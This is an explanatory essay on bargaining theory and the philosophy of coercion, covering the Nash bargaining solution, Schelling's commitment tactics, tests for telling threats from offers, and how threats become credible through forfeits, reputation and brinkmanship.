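# Threats and Commitment in Bargaining, Including Threats to Make Others Suffer

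## Bargaining, disagreement and commitment

In bargaining theory, a threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless that party gives something up, when carrying out the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. For example, a union might threaten to strike over a few cents an hour, though its members would lose their wages, or a government might threaten nuclear retaliation for a border skirmish. The threatened party is the target, what it gives up to avoid the harm is a concession, and carrying out the threat after the target refuses is execution. Economists and military strategists developed much of the basic theory from the 1950s onwards to understand strikes, price wars and the arms race. Later writers have asked what happens when a threatener can put pressure on a target by threatening to make others it cares about suffer, and whether anyone can make such threats rarer,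 or less destructive when a threatener carries them out.

Most of the difficulties already turn up in ordinary haggling, and the tools for analysing them come from there.

### Utility and the bargaining problem

Game theorists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. The function must also represent preferences between gambles. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined a Mr Smith who will get either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Buick has a utility of 6 for him and the Cadillac 10. The toss then has an expected utility of 8, the average of the two weighted by their probabilities, and Smith should swap it for any certain prize with a utility above 8. Such a function exists for anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions, such as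 never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

The scale is arbitrary. Smith's numbers would describe the same preferences if they were all multiplied by three, or if 50 were added to each. So if an outcome has a utility of 8 for both Smith and his neighbour, that does not mean they are equally pleased with it.

A bargaining problem arises when two people could cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way and have to settle on one. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) lays out the standard description, which needs only a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains all the pairs of utilities that some possible agreement would produce. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the two people end up with if they agree on nothing. Either person can cause disagreement by withholding consent, so neither has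 reason to accept less than their disagreement payoff.

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and neither worse off, and an outcome is Pareto optimal if no such improvement is possible. Sensible bargainers should at least reach a Pareto optimal outcome, but that requirement does little to narrow their choice. If two people are dividing 10 in cash, every division that uses up the money is Pareto optimal, including one that gives it all to one person.

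Nash proposed a way to pick one point. Write the disagreement point as (d₁, d₂). The Nash solution is the feasible pair (u₁, u₂) that maximises the product of the two gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

among the pairs that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff. For two people who divide 10, value money at its face amount and get nothing if they fail to agree, the product x(10 − x) peaks at an even split. Now let the first person have 4 waiting for her elsewhere if the talks collapse. The product becomes (x − 4)(10 − x), and the peak moves to x = 7: she gets her 4, plus half of the remaining 6. The pie is the same size and nobody has become a better talker. Only the disagreement point has moved.

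Nash wrote down four conditions for a reasonable solution and proved that only the product rule meets them all. The outcome should be Pareto optimal. If the situation is symmetric, the two bargainers should gain equally. Changing the arbitrary scale of either bargainer's utility should make no difference. And if the bargainers would settle on some agreement, they should still settle on it when other agreements are removed from the feasible set.

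The proof starts by rescaling the two sides' utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the product-maximising point is at (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that pair and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set with (1, 1) on its edge. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from the larger set, and by the fourth condition it remains the choice when the extra options are removed.

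In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter a knife, a ball, a whip and other small items without money. The best trade by his rule leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5, for a product of 60. Bill's units differ from Jack's, and the rule doesn't require comparing them, so the larger number doesn't mean that Bill benefits more.

The fourth condition has drawn much argument. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had from any agreement the other would accept. The two rules agree in many simple problems, but they differ in an example from Kıbrıs. The European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union low. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is the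 square root of t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Nash's rule puts the tariff at 1/3, with payoffs of 0.67 for the Union and 0.58 for the candidate. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule puts it at 0.38, and both get 0.62. The square root represents the candidate's dislike of risk. If the candidate's payoff were t instead, the tariff would be 1/2 under either rule, so its dislike of risk lowers the tariff under both rules, and by more under Nash's.

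In his 1950 paper, Nash considered only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This assumption rules out threats, which a party able to do harm on its own could use to try to shift the disagreement point.

### Three small games

The Nash solution specifies the outcome of bargaining but not the moves by which people reach it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash also modelled the negotiation itself, as a game in which each player chooses a strategy. The usual tool for such games is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player is doing as well as she can, given the other's strategy.

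In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money will take 1 over 0, and a proposer who knows this will offer 1 and keep 9. But if the responder turns down anything below 5, and the proposer knows it, he does best to offer 5. This is also a Nash equilibrium, though an odd one, because it depends on a refusal that would cost the responder money at the moment she made it.

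In the demand game, both players name the share they want at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the 10 available, each player gets what she asked for. Otherwise, both get the disagreement payoff, which here is 0. Any two demands that add up to exactly 10 form an equilibrium, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. Demands of 10 and 10 also form an equilibrium, because both players get nothing but neither could do better by changing only her own demand. Nash's 1953 version, which Kıbrıs describes, left some chance that incompatible demands would be met anyway. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

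Chicken has two drivers heading straight at each other. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the drivers could agree to let a fair coin decide who swerves, each would have an expected payoff of (5 − 1)/2 = 2. Without an agreement there are three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver chooses at random and goes straight with probability 5/104 (just under 5 per cent), so they crash about once in 430 meetings. Even this small risk of a crash leaves each driver with an expected payoff slightly below zero, compared with 2 from the coin toss.

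*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, illustrates the same situation with two countries that dispute a territory. Each can mobilise its army or refrain. If only one mobilises, it takes the territory without a fight. If both mobilise, war is likely. Less obviously, over a plausible range of payoffs, improving the outcome for the side that backs down makes war less likely, because a country that loses less by backing down has less reason to risk mobilising.

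In Chicken, the payoffs alone don't determine which driver swerves. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, analyses a similar game in which two people each choose whether to claim a valuable object or defer. He interprets property rights as a solution to this kind of problem. Everyone expects the owner to claim and the other person to defer, and given that expectation, both do best to comply. Where no such custom exists, one person may try to get the object by committing not to defer.

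### Why fewer options can be better

An extra option can hurt a bargainer because the other side takes it into account, whereas a person choosing alone can ignore it. Suppose one driver in Chicken speeds up until he can no longer stop or turn, and the other driver sees this. The second driver now gets −1 by swerving and −100 by driving straight, so he swerves. By removing one of his own options, the first driver gets 5, which is more than the coin toss would have given him.

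Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) built a theory of tactics on this observation. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In 1993, Schelling recalled that the idea had come to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would go higher, so announcing a limit achieves nothing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Every price above $16,000 now leaves him worse off than walking away, because he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. His limit is now real, so the seller accepts $16,000 if that is still better for him than no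 sale.

A commitment is an arrangement that makes a party act as announced even when it would later prefer not to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a formal version due to Renou (2009), in which each player announces a subset of her own actions before play and then chooses only from that subset. By ruling out some of her own threats, a player can encourage others to cooperate, and everyone may end up better off.

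Schelling recognized that the tactic fails easily. In the house example, the seller can find the person the buyer bet with and offer him a little money to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the bet will pay nothing. A commitment is of little use if someone can cheaply undo it or if the other side never hears about it. Both sides may also be able to use the tactic, and if buyer and seller commit to incompatible prices before hearing from each other, there is no sale.

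A commitment to fight deters an attack only if the other side also wants to avoid fighting. Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, illustrates the logic of burning bridges with the Red Army at Stalingrad, defending the city with the Volga and a single bridge behind it. Both armies want the city, and both rank fighting last. If the bridge stands, the defenders will retreat when attacked, so the Germans attack. If the defenders blow it up, they will have to fight when attacked, so the Germans pass the city by. Slantchev adds that the actual battle went differently. There is a fair amount of evidence that the Soviet troops had no way to retreat, yet Hitler attacked anyway because he wanted the city as a trophy. The logic is sound given the preferences in the model, but a general who burns a bridge is relying on his enemy to have those preferences.

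It is hard to say how often people use the tactic knowingly. Schelling thought that union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks, and governments that stir up public opinion before a summit, may be deliberately limiting their own ability to concede. He admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether they do this by calculation, instinct or accident.

### Alice and Bob

Threats can be analyzed in the same way, with one more complication. Alice demands that Bob transfer 40 to her. If he refuses and she carries out her threat, she loses 10 and he loses 100. These numbers are illustrative utilities, measured from each party's starting point.

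| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Bob concedes | +40 | −40 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −10 | −100 |

Carrying out the threat is the worst outcome for both Alice and Bob, so moving from there to either of the other outcomes would be a Pareto improvement. Moving from no threat to a concession would not be, because Bob loses what Alice gains. But once Bob has refused, Alice can only choose between carrying out the threat, which loses her 10, and dropping it, which returns them both to 0. Bob can work out that she would rather drop it.

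If Alice has bound herself in advance and Bob knows it, he pays, because paying gives him −40 and refusing gives him −100. But Bob can bind himself too. If Alice learns, before she has committed to anything, that he will not pay under any circumstances, she can gain nothing by threatening him and may lose 10.

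## What makes a proposal a threat

The example makes Alice's demand for 40 a threat by specifying both Bob's starting point and what Alice would lose by harming him. In real disputes, people often disagree about one or both. Alice may say she is collecting a debt, quoting a price or enforcing a rule, while Bob calls it extortion.

Two tests help to distinguish threats from other proposals. Under the baseline test, Alice's proposal is a threat if it would leave Bob worse off than some standard of comparison, such as what would normally happen or what he has a right to. Under the cost test, it is a threat if she would do the harmful thing only to influence what Bob does. An armed robber who would rather not shoot anyone is making a threat under both tests, but the tests give different results in cases involving mortgages, bread and prison sentences.

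### Promises, deterrence and two meanings of "threat"

Some threats only announce a harm, while others are meant to influence what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* gives "you'll pay for that" as an example of the first kind and "violators will be prosecuted" as an example of the second. Bargaining theory deals with the second kind.

Economists also use "threat" to mean a harmful option, whether or not anyone mentions it. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, distinguish this meaning from a threat as a message. In one of their games, the first player can share, which gives her 7 and the second player 13, or grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept 3 and leave her with 17, or punish her so that both get 0. He has the option to punish even if he says nothing, and he makes a threat in the message sense when he tells her he will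 punish her if she grabs. An observer can't tell from the payoffs whether he would be defending a fair share or extorting a large one.

A promise offers a benefit in return for compliance. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that a threat is costly to its maker if it fails, while a promise is costly if it succeeds. Alice loses her 10 only if Bob refuses. If she had instead promised him 10 for doing what she wants, she would pay only if he agreed.

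Deterrence is an aim, and people can pursue it by threatening a punishment or promising a reward. In Slantchev's example, a government could use either to deter North Korea from starting a nuclear programme. It could also use either for compellence, which means getting an opponent to do something, such as dismantling a programme it already has. A deterrent threat can stand for decades without anyone acting on it, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can stall. So a government that says it is deterring an enemy, not threatening it, has stated its aim without saying how it will pursue it.

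### Nozick and the baseline

The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms for most later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of his conditions. Alice coerces Bob out of doing something if she aims to keep him from doing it and tells him that she will respond in a way that makes it less attractive than not doing it, and if he finds this credible and refrains, partly to make her response less likely.

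On this account, coercion has to succeed, so if Bob refuses, Alice has only tried to coerce him. That makes sense for deciding whether to blame Bob for what he did under pressure. It is less useful in bargaining theory, where refused threats matter most because Alice may carry them out.

These conditions also don't separate threats from trade. A travel agent who says "no payment, no holiday" ties an unwelcome result to the customer's choice too. The encyclopedia's test compares the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less with a baseline. For a robber's victim, that half is keeping her purse and getting hurt. People normally keep their purses without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. For the travel agent's customer, it is keeping his money and staying at home. People normally get no free holidays, so the agent is making an offer. The wording alone doesn't settle whether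 a proposal is a threat, since "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean what people predict or what they may rightly demand, and he saw that the two can differ. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave offers to skip today's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. Most readers will think the slave is acting under a threat.

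Nozick's solution was to use whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the moral one. Michael Gorr went further and argued that the recipient's preferences should decide in every case. This classifies too much as a threat. Customers would prefer free electricity, so by that standard a company that cuts off people who don't pay is threatening them. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion, which the encyclopedia treats as the standard work, uses a moral baseline. In his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, and it coerces him only if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

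Nozick also considered an addict whose regular dealer suddenly refuses to sell to him unless he beats someone up. Because the addict could normally buy the drug for money, Nozick thought the dealer was threatening to withhold it. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his essay, objects that by the same reasoning, a shop that sharply raises the price of bread threatens its regular customers. According to a second handout from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt raised a similar objection. He proposed a "subtraction baseline", meaning what would have happened if the person making the proposal had never intervened. On this baseline, a merchant who raises prices is making a worse offer, not a threat, because without the merchant there would be no goods to buy.

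The subtraction test, which compares a proposal with what would happen if the proposer were absent, handles rescuers poorly. It counts a passer-by's demand for a fortune to pull a drowning man out of the water as an offer, since without her he would drown. Frankfurt added an exception for such cases. Withholding a benefit can be a threat if the recipient badly needs it, can't readily get it elsewhere, and faces an unfair price, so the test again depends on moral judgement.

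The proposer can also manipulate the baseline before making the proposal. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute man on an island whose only prospective employer offers him barely enough to live on. The wage improves on what he has, but if the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman would compare it with what the man could earn on the mainland. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* suggests treating the employer's interference with boat building as the coercion and the wage as an exploitative offer. On either description, comparing the wage only with the man's situation on the day of the offer would miss what the employer has done.

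### Would Alice do it anyway?

Scott Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that most philosophers since Nozick have explained coercion by what happens to the target. The cost test instead depends on what Alice, who makes the proposal, would do if she knew that nothing she did could change Bob's behaviour. Telling Bob about the harm is a warning if she would still carry it out, and a threat if she would not.

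Nozick needed something close to this test to separate threats from warnings. The *Coercion* handout describes his example of an employer who announces that he will close if the workers vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing only to sway the vote, and warning them if he would close anyway and says so simply to inform them. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it in the hope of discouraging the workers from voting for the union. By the cost test he is giving a warning, since his motive for speaking doesn't affect whether he will close. Nozick also thought that an employer who doesn't mind either way is making a threat if he decides to close in order to influence the vote. The cost test has no clear answer there, because he loses nothing by closing.

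If Alice is going to do the harm anyway, Bob is better off knowing. If she would do it only to influence him, he would be better off if she knew that no message could reach him, because then she would have no reason to make the threat.

The legal philosopher Grant Lamond also held that coercive threats are distinctively wrong in that the threatener proposes to do something "because it is unwelcome to the recipient" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that even a bluff is likely to be more seriously wrong than a false warning about some other danger, and wrong in a different way. Both views give a reason to distinguish a threat from a warning when the listener faces the same loss.

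The cost test has to leave out the benefits of a reputation for carrying out threats. Alice might harm Bob so that Carol and Dave will pay her next year. If that counted as a reason to harm him anyway, many serious extortionists' threats would be classified as warnings. A better test is therefore whether she would do the harm even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

The cost test can still give uncomfortable results. Suppose Alice would save 10 by dumping waste in a stream that runs past Bob's house, and she asks him for 40 not to do it. She would dump the waste if he didn't pay, so by the cost test her proposal is a promise. By the moral baseline, it is a threat if Bob has a right to clean water. The cost test also classes the proposal of Nozick's slave owner as a promise, if he really would continue the beatings otherwise.

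### Five hard cases

Each "yes" in the table is a reason to call the proposal a threat.

| Proposal | Worse than what normally happens? | Worse than the target is owed? | Would the speaker avoid it if it changed nobody's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the mortgage or lose the house | No | No, if the loan was fair | Only if repossession loses money |
| Offer me at least half or I refuse | Yes, if people usually accept less | No | Yes |
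| Pay a decent price or I bin the loaf | Yes, if leftovers usually go cheaply | No | Yes, once the loaf exists |
| Steal and you go to prison | No, where police enforce the law | No, if the penalty is just | Usually |
| Threaten me and I still won't pay | Yes, if targets usually pay | No | Yes, if the threatener is certain to go through with it |

Suppose Bob has stopped paying his mortgage. Repossessing his house would bring the lender 75, a sale price of 90 less 15 in legal costs, while leaving him alone would bring in nothing. The lender will therefore take the house whatever Bob does, and a letter telling him so is a warning. If the local market collapses and the house would sell for only 10, repossession loses 5, and the same letter becomes a threat. Neither baseline has changed, because borrowers in default can still expect to lose their houses and have still agreed to it. A judge would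 probably find it odd that house prices could turn a warning into a threat, but the change matters to Bob because the lender now has a reason to back down.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer of 4 out of 10 gives up 4 and makes the proposer lose 6. By the cost test, her announcement that she will reject anything below half is a threat, because carrying it out leaves her worse off. By the subtraction baseline it isn't, because the proposer would have had nothing without her. The results are the same for a responder who insists on 9, so distinguishing between the two responders requires a view about what split is fair. This remains true if the responder sometimes accepts a low offer.

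Suppose a loaf costs a baker 1 to make, is worth 3 to his only customer, and will be stale by morning. Once he has baked it, he does better selling it at any price above zero than throwing it away, so refusing to sell for less than 1 is a threat by the cost test. Before he bakes, the same refusal is not a threat, because he wouldn't make a loaf he expected to sell for 0.10, and holding out for 1 only avoids a loss. Whether the cost test counts this refusal as a threat therefore depends on when the test is applied. Refusing to sell for less than 2.90 is a threat at either time, because even before baking he would gladly have agreed to 1.50, and he is risking that profit to get a higher price. By the subtraction baseline, a customer who goes home without bread has lost nothing in any of these cases.

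Prisons are expensive, and although they keep some burglars off the streets, a government would have much less reason to pay for them if it could deter nobody. By the cost test, then, the criminal law is largely a system of threats. William Edmundson uses a moral baseline and reaches the opposite conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that if the state may justly punish a thief, it isn't threatening to leave him worse off than he ought to be, so enforcing the law is not coercive. On this view, a gang that demands protection money is making a threat, but a just government may not be making one when it says it will seize the property of people who don't pay their taxes. Wertheimer and Lamond prefer to say that coercion can be justified.

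In an example from Frankfurt, a judge gives a convicted thief, who has already spent the money, a choice between paying fifty dollars and serving ten years. The judge is both threatening him with prison and offering him a bargain. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, traces much of the difficulty to the habit, since Nozick, of treating coercion as pressure on someone's will. He starts instead from the power to enforce a decision by force or the threat of force, so the criminal law counts as coercive without any baseline.

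By the cost test, Bob's announcement that "I will ignore all threats" can itself be a threat. If Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat, Bob loses 60 more by refusing than by paying, and his refusal hurts Alice as well. He is announcing that he will accept that extra loss in order to change what she does. If Alice isn't bound, she will back down, so he loses nothing by refusing. The baseline test distinguishes Bob from Alice more clearly, because Alice had 0 before she approached Bob and keeps it if she leaves him alone.

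A narrower definition requires that carrying out the proposal would both harm the other person and leave the proposer worse off. If harm is measured against how the other person would have fared without the proposer (the subtraction baseline), this definition excludes the responder, the baker and Bob, who would make themselves worse off without harming the other person. It includes Alice. It also excludes the polluter, who loses nothing by polluting, and includes a state that locks up thieves only to deter others. Anyone who finds those last two results backwards is probably using a moral baseline.

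### Is "threat" just a word for other people's commitments?

A sceptic could say that these distinctions don't matter. People describe their own commitments as deterrence or standing firm and their opponents' as threats, and game theory provides no basis for correcting them. Any conditional proposal can be worded as an offer. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so a payoff of −100 doesn't show harm until someone decides what counts as zero. The sceptic could also ask how Bob's refusal differs from Alice's demand if both pass the cost test.

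One reply is that whether Alice would do something anyway is a fact about her preferences. Bob can be wrong about it, and Alice can lie about it, but it doesn't depend on whether either of them approves. This answers the charge that the label is arbitrary, but not the point about Bob's refusal, which needs a baseline.

A second reply uses the subtraction baseline, which is what each party would have had without the other. Bob would have been better off if Alice had never heard of him, but Alice loses nothing from Bob's rule if she leaves him alone. This difference remains however much she dislikes the rule. It is harder to establish between neighbours, former spouses or countries that share a river, because there may be no sensible way to determine the baseline.

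It also helps to ask whether two people could both make the same commitment and still reach a deal. If two bargainers dividing 10 each insist on half, both can have it, but if each insists on 9, they get nothing. This test separates the modest responder from the greedy one, which neither of the original tests could do. But it assumes that the two agree on what they are dividing. A baker who has already paid for flour, for example, may want that money back before splitting the rest.

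Payoffs alone don't identify the threatener, as the sceptic says, but that doesn't make the label meaningless. Once two parties agree on what each would have had without the other, facts about what each stands to lose settle many of the remaining cases. If they can't agree on that, they are arguing about who is entitled to what. Even people who want a moral baseline disagree about how to build one. Zimmerman notes in *Coercive Wage Offers* that Nozick relied on prior rights alone, while others would also consider what produces the most utility.

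### When the rule depends on the label

The disagreement becomes dangerous when someone adopts a special rule for threats. Suppose Alice and Bob both follow the rule "never make threats and never give in to them". Alice believes Bob owes her 40 from an earlier deal, and Bob believes he has paid. She says she will sue unless he pays, which would cost her 10 and him 100. Alice thinks she is asking for her own money back, and that dropping the case would mean giving in to a man who refuses to return it. Bob thinks she is extorting 40 from him, so he refuses, and she sues. They end up with −10 and −100, the worst outcome for both, though each has kept to the rule as they understand it. Without the rule, Bob would have paid 40 to avoid losing 100.

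They needed a shared baseline, in this case an agreed way of deciding whether the debt existed. More goodwill wouldn't necessarily have helped, because neither was trying to exploit the other. Two parties who reject unfair offers can have the same problem if they disagree about what is fair. Even if an agent detects threats automatically, whoever designs the detector has to choose a baseline for it.

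The baseline also has to be hard to manipulate. Slantchev describes how a government can choose the status quo so that its response will look like a punishment or a reward. It can make the present situation pleasant and threaten to spoil it, or make it unpleasant and promise relief. If Bob's rule compares each proposal only with how things stood just before it, Alice can harm him first and then propose to stop in return for a concession, and his rule will classify that as an offer. To catch this, he has to compare her proposal with how things stood before she started harming him.

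Two bargainers can use a baseline without thinking it is just. Property rights, on Myerson's account, need only a shared expectation about who will defer. A baseline can work the same way, and it will prevent some fights. But Nozick's slave and his owner may also share an expectation about the next beating, and the slave has good reason to reject that expectation as a baseline.

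## When threats are believed and when they are carried out

Even if Alice and Bob agree that her demand for 40 is a threat, Bob has to decide whether to believe it. She would lose by carrying it out, yet people do pay extortionists, and extortionists sometimes hurt those who refuse.

### Reasoning back from a refusal

Game theorists analyse a sequence of moves by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision and working towards the first. Alice moves last, and after a refusal she would drop the threat rather than lose 10. Bob can foresee this, so he expects 0 from refusing and −40 from conceding, and he refuses. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she won't make the threat if doing so would leave her even slightly worse off.

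Nash equilibrium alone isn't enough to give this result. Suppose Alice plans to threaten Bob and to carry out the threat if he refuses, and Bob plans to concede. Bob does best to concede given her plan, since −40 is better than −100. Alice gets 40 and never has to carry out the threat, which would make her lose 10. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium.

Reinhard Selten's stricter standard, subgame perfection, rules it out. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where the players know everything that has happened so far. The players' plans must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. After a refusal, only Alice's choice between −10 and 0 remains, and her plan is to choose −10.

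This argument assumes that Bob knows Alice's payoffs, that she is free to choose after he refuses, and that her choice does not affect her dealings with anyone else. A threat can become credible when any of these assumptions fails.

### How sure Bob has to be

Bob will rarely be certain what Alice would do. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg analysed this problem in a 1959 lecture, published as Ellsberg (1968), *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. In his game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can punish or accept.

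Let p be the probability that Bob gives to execution. If he refuses, he expects to lose 100p. If he concedes, he loses 40 for sure. He therefore concedes when p is above 40/100, and this threshold is his critical risk. In general, if Bob gets r when he refuses and nothing happens, c when he concedes, and h when he refuses and Alice executes, his critical risk is

(r − c) / (r − h).

If Alice demands 70 instead of 40, the critical risk rises to 70 per cent. If she demands 40 but can do 200 of harm, it falls to 20 per cent. Her own loss from carrying out the threat affects Bob's decision only through his estimate of p. Slantchev therefore rejects the common claim that a credible threat has to hurt the target more than the threatener. An irrevocably committed Alice would get her 40 even if she would lose 200 by carrying out the threat.

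Ellsberg took part in American policy-making during both the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the escalation in Vietnam. In Ellsberg (1970), *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, he uses critical risk to explain why pressure worked in the first case and failed in the second. He observes that the Soviet leaders fully controlled the missiles in Cuba and could remove them without endangering their own regime, and that the American public plainly supported the president. North Vietnam had far more at stake than American officials realised, so its critical risk was much higher. The risk it actually saw was lower, and Washington could do little to change either. Ellsberg was writing after the bombing had failed, when it was easy to conclude that North Vietnam's critical risk had been high. To use the idea beforehand, officials would have needed to know how much North Vietnam would lose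 by complying, which they had misjudged.

### Ways of being believed

Ellsberg lists four ways a threatener can become believable. She can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for her to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg adds that some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational.

A forfeit works like the house buyer's bet with a third person. Suppose Alice loses 10 by carrying out a threat but must pay 15 if she drops it. She will then carry it out if Bob refuses, so Bob concedes.

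A machine can remove the choice of whether to carry out a threat, but it may also carry out the threat when nobody has refused a demand. Slantchev recounts that during the Cold War the United States kept many of its bombers in the air, and that in a crisis they headed for their targets. If the order to turn back had not reached them, they could have started a war after the two governments had settled the crisis. A later protocol had them wait outside Soviet territory and go home unless they received an explicit order to attack. This reduced the risk of an unintended attack, but it meant that someone again had to decide whether to carry out the threat.

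Alice can also let someone else carry out the threat who would mind doing it less. Slantchev mentions proposals to give West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons. The reasoning was that Germans would be more willing than Americans to use them against invading Russians. But delegation works only if Bob believes that Alice can't overrule her delegate. If she can't but Bob thinks she can, he may refuse her demand and suffer harm that she can no longer stop.

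Any commitment also needs a trigger, and the target may be able to stop just short of it. In another of Slantchev's examples, the Soviets send advisers to East Germany, then tanks, then a division, and then cut the road to West Berlin, without any step that clearly counts as an invasion. The American troops stationed in Europe were too few to win a land war, but they helped deter a serious attack because the Soviets could not have made one without killing many of them, and Washington would then have found it hard not to fight.

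Reputation gives Alice a reason to execute even when nothing forces her to. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* separates extortion in a single encounter from cases in which the outcome also sends a signal to other people. Suppose that after each encounter there is a chance d that Alice meets another target, and that targets pay her as long as she has never backed down. Executing a threat then costs her 10 today and protects an expected income of

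40 × (d + d² + d³ + …) = 40d / (1 − d).

This covers the 10 once d reaches 1/5. But the calculation assumes that later targets will pay. If they would refuse whatever she did, carrying out the threat would earn her nothing, and she would have no reason to do it. Both patterns are equilibria of the same repeated game, so having many future targets makes reputation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

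Alice's reputation may not make her threats credible if everyone knows which encounter is the last. The last target has no reason to fear her, because she will have no reputation left to protect. The second-to-last target can work out that Alice won't get the final payment by carrying out her threat, and so refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, back to the first. It fails if the targets suspect that Alice might be someone who always carries out her threats. She may then carry out early threats to encourage that suspicion.

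### Leaving something to chance

Since Bob concedes at any risk above 40 per cent, Alice doesn't need to make execution certain. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, worked out when a smaller risk is better for the threatener. Let q be the probability of execution after a refusal, and let F be the probability that Alice has misjudged Bob and that no threat would move him. As long as q is just above the critical risk, her expected payoff is about

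40(1 − F) − 10qF.

With certain execution, the threat is worth making only if F is below 80 per cent. With q near 40 per cent, it is worth making if F is below about 91 per cent, because she loses an average of 4 instead of 10 when the threat fails. Schelling noted that this rests on a special assumption, which he compared to dividing burglars into those who steal for money, whom a modest risk of prison deters, and those who steal for fun, whom nothing deters. If burglars differ by degrees, a higher risk deters more of them.

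A threat can also be carried out by accident. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver accelerates and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. To make the threat believable, he has to start carrying it out, and there is some chance of a crash before the hitchhiker can comply. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never dare reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. Economists Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) point out that if a threat always works, its size has no obvious limit, because nobody ever has to carry it out. The risk of error makes an enormous threat too dangerous when a smaller one would do.

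The chance must lie outside Alice's control. If she says she will toss a coin and carry out the threat on heads, she still has to choose between −10 and 0 when it lands on heads. In Schelling's account, the uncertainty comes from false alarms, panic, other parties and faults in decision-making. He thought that a limited war between great powers deters partly because it creates a risk of general war that neither side fully controls. Such a threat can remain credible after someone defies it without disaster, because escaping harm once doesn't show that there was no risk.

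Deliberately creating a shared risk of this kind is called brinkmanship, and the standard example is the Cuban missile crisis. In *'We Haven't Got But One More Day'*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) modelled the crisis as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time, with parameters taken from historical studies. They estimate that the probability of nuclear war rose as high as 60 per cent over the thirteen days, and argue that both sides lost control of the risk. The estimate depends on their choice of parameters and can't be confirmed from one crisis that ended peacefully. Still, brinkmanship requires each side to keep the risk at a level it can accept, and neither leader could have measured the risk any better at the time.

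Sharing a risk can even weaken the threatener. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) models a defender who builds up conventional forces and then, if a challenger chooses to challenge, fights or yields. Fighting carries a constant danger of accidental nuclear war, so long wars are more dangerous than short ones, and wars between equals last longest. For example, if the parameters that govern how fast a war ends through nuclear accident and through conventional victory are equal, a war between equals ends in a nuclear exchange one time in five. A war in which one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning does so about one time in twelve.

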